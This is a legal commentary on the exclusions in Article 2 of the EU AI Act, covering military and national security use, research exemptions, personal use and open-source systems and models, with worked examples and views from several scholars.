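Article 2(3) excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as someone markets them, puts them into service or uses them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies to private contractors as well as ministries. It also covers systems that are not on the EU market if their output is used in the EU only for those purposes.

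An army might buy a facial recognition system to identify enemy fighters in drone footage, then lend it to the police for one weekend to look for wanted people in a football crowd. The exclusion depends on a system's purpose, not its origin, and the words "in so far" allow it to cover the army's use but not the police's. Under Recital 24, a military system comes within the Act if someone uses it "temporarily or permanently" for other purposes, such as law enforcement or public security, so one weekend is enough. Whoever uses it that way should ensure that it complies with the Act.

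Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, expect that a military system reused in this way would usually be high-risk and need a CE marking, the EU's sign of product conformity, but they doubt that anything guarantees compliance. Their doubt is reasonable, because the police would need technical documentation that the army's supplier never had to write. Article 5 also bans most live facial recognition by police in public places, so the weekend loan might be unlawful even if the documentation were complete. If the supplier had offered the system to both armies and police forces from the start, recital 24 would make the supplier responsible for compliance, while the army's use would stay excluded.

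It is harder to tell whether the Act covers counter-terrorism. The Act does not define national security, and Constantino and van der Linden note that the term can extend from secret services to police intelligence units. But the Act's definition of law enforcement includes preventing threats to public security. A police unit tracking a suspected bomber could fit both categories, and its government would have an incentive to call the work national security, which the Act exempts.

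In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about telecommunications data, the EU Court of Justice held that a state cannot avoid EU law merely by invoking national security. Constantino and van der Linden cite the judgment to argue that the legislature did not have to exclude national security from the Act. The judgment may be less useful against the exclusion as enacted, because the Court relied partly on the fact that private telecoms companies were handling the data, whereas Article 2(3) applies whatever type of entity is involved. A court could still examine whether a purpose is really, and exclusively, national security.

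Article 2(4) excludes public authorities of non-EU countries, such as police forces, and international organisations when they use AI under agreements on law enforcement or judicial cooperation with the EU or its member states. They must provide adequate safeguards for fundamental rights. Constantino and van der Linden object that the agency seeking a partner's help may be the one judging whether that partner's safeguards are good enough. They also find it unclear whether private suppliers can rely on the exclusion, although the text names only authorities and organisations, which suggests that they cannot.

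### Research, and a university model that reaches a hospital

Article 2 contains two research exclusions that differ in how long they last. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models built and put into service solely for scientific research and development, along with their output. Researchers can keep using such a system under this exclusion indefinitely. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on any system, including commercial ones, but only until someone places the system on the market or puts it into service.

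If a university team trains a model on archived patient records to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a hospital starts using it on its wards two years later, the Act applies from then on. Recital 25 preserves the duties that arise when a research project leads to a system on the market or in service. The dispute is over whether the Act also applies during the two years before the hospital uses the model.

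Hoeren (2025), in *Rechtsgutachten zur Bedeutung der europäischen KI-Verordnung für Hochschulen*, a legal opinion for German universities, reads Article 2(6) narrowly. On his reading, the exemption depends on the purpose the developers have in mind, not on what they are currently doing with the system. If a team plans clinical use, or merely considers it possible, Article 2(6) never applies. The team can still rely on Article 2(8) during development, but only until it puts the system into service by using it for its intended purpose. The Act therefore applies once doctors at the university's own clinic start acting on the system's predictions, even if everyone involved calls the project research.

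The word "sole" in Article 2(6) supports Hoeren, but it is severe to withhold the exclusion whenever practical use is merely possible. Few medical researchers would rule out that their work might one day help patients, so the exclusion would cover little in medicine. Withholding it only when there is a concrete plan for practical use would fit the wording nearly as well. Sousa e Silva describes the exclusion more loosely, as one for activities "in the laboratory". Constantino and van der Linden find the border between research and early product development unclear, and worry that this uncertainty could hold back innovation.

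They also describe a possible abuse, in which an organisation uses a risk model to decide whom to investigate and calls this research into the model's performance. That should fail the "sole purpose" test, because the model affects real decisions. But the people under investigation may never find out about it.

There is usually a trial after the work on archived records and before routine use. If the model analyses current patients and doctors see its warnings, the team is testing in real-world conditions, which Article 2(8) expressly keeps within the Act. Separate provisions govern such tests of high-risk systems and generally require the participants' informed consent. A silent trial, in which nobody sees the model's predictions about current patients, is harder to classify because the data and setting are real but no one's treatment depends on the result.

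Hoeren advises universities to prepare for compliance during development in any case. The technical documentation for a high-risk system must be ready before the system is released and must describe the test data, which is hard to reconstruct years later. If an outside funder requires the finished system to be published, the provider is the university or the funder, whichever publishes it under its own name.

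### Personal use, and a hobby that earns money

Article 2(10) exempts people from deployers' obligations when they use AI "in the course of a purely personal non-professional activity". The exemption covers only natural persons, so a small club registered as an association does not benefit. It also doesn't change the provider's duties, so a company that provides a chatbot has the same obligations whether a customer uses it to plan a wedding or to run a business.

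A retired teacher makes AI videos in which well-known politicians appear to sing, and sends them to friends. Professional deployers must disclose that such deepfakes are artificial, but the teacher is exempt. The videos become popular, so the teacher opens a public channel, which after some months earns €400 a month from advertising. The Act contains no income threshold and does not define "professional". Regular advertising income from a channel run to earn it probably makes the activity professional, so the teacher should label the videos. A single unexpected payment would be weaker evidence.

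Even unpaid use may not be exempt. Sousa e Silva expects a restrictive reading, under which a lawyer or teacher who generates images for a conference talk is acting professionally. The teacher with the public channel may even have lost the exemption before the first payment. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a data protection case, the EU Court of Justice held that publishing personal data online to an unlimited audience was not a purely personal activity. Constantino and van der Linden, by contrast, treat spreading an urban myth on social media as personal use, and criticise the Act for not requiring transparency in such cases. Their reading gives more weight to the word "non-professional", which the data protection rule lacked. Neither reading is clearly wrong, and labelling the video takes almost no effort.

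If the teacher writes a video generator and sells it, Article 2(10) is no help, because selling a system makes the teacher a provider.

### Open-source systems and open-source models

A free and open-source licence lets anyone use, change and pass on software. Article 2(12) excludes AI systems released under such licences, unless someone places them on the market or puts them into service as high-risk systems, or they fall under Article 5 (the banned practices) or Article 50 (the transparency duties).

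If a company publishes a tool for ranking job applicants under an open licence and lets employers download it for free, the open-source exclusion does not apply, because recruitment is a high-risk use. The company has the same duties as a competitor that charges for its product. A volunteer who posts similar code with no business behind it has a better argument for avoiding those duties, because a system is placed on the market only in the course of commercial activity. An employer that runs the code on real applicants is still a deployer of a high-risk system.

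Article 2(12) exempts openly licensed AI systems from the Act, except for high-risk systems, banned practices and cases covered by the transparency rules. Because of these exceptions, Sousa e Silva calls the text "completely useless". That is a slight overstatement, because the exemption still frees a company that supplies or uses an openly licensed spam filter from the AI literacy duty.

Hoeren finds another effect on anyone who adapts open-source software. If an employer turns an openly licensed program for sorting documents into a tool for ranking applicants, the change of purpose makes the employer the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider would normally have to supply information and technical access, but an open-source developer whose system was not high-risk is exempt from this duty. The employer therefore takes on all the duties of a provider but may lack the information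 to fulfil them.

People who face decisions by open-source systems mostly keep the right to an explanation under Article 86, though Constantino and van der Linden complain that they lose it. That right concerns high-risk systems, which stay covered whatever their licence.

Article 53(2) separately exempts some providers of general-purpose models from preparing technical documentation for authorities and an information package for companies that build on the model. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a licence that permits access, use, modification and distribution, and must publish the model's parameters and information about its architecture and use. The provider must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data, the two duties that Sousa e Silva lists as remaining. Models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones,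 do not qualify for the exemption.

Constantino and van der Linden go further, concluding from Article 2(12) that open-source general-purpose models are exempt from all of these duties, even when they pose a systemic risk. Hoeren disagrees, and has the better argument. Article 2(12) refers to AI systems, which the Act distinguishes from models. If Article 2(12) exempted every open model, the limited relief in Article 53(2) would be pointless. If the ranking tool runs on an openly licensed language model, the model's maker may therefore be spared some paperwork under Article 53(2), but the company that publishes the tool must still meet every high-risk duty.
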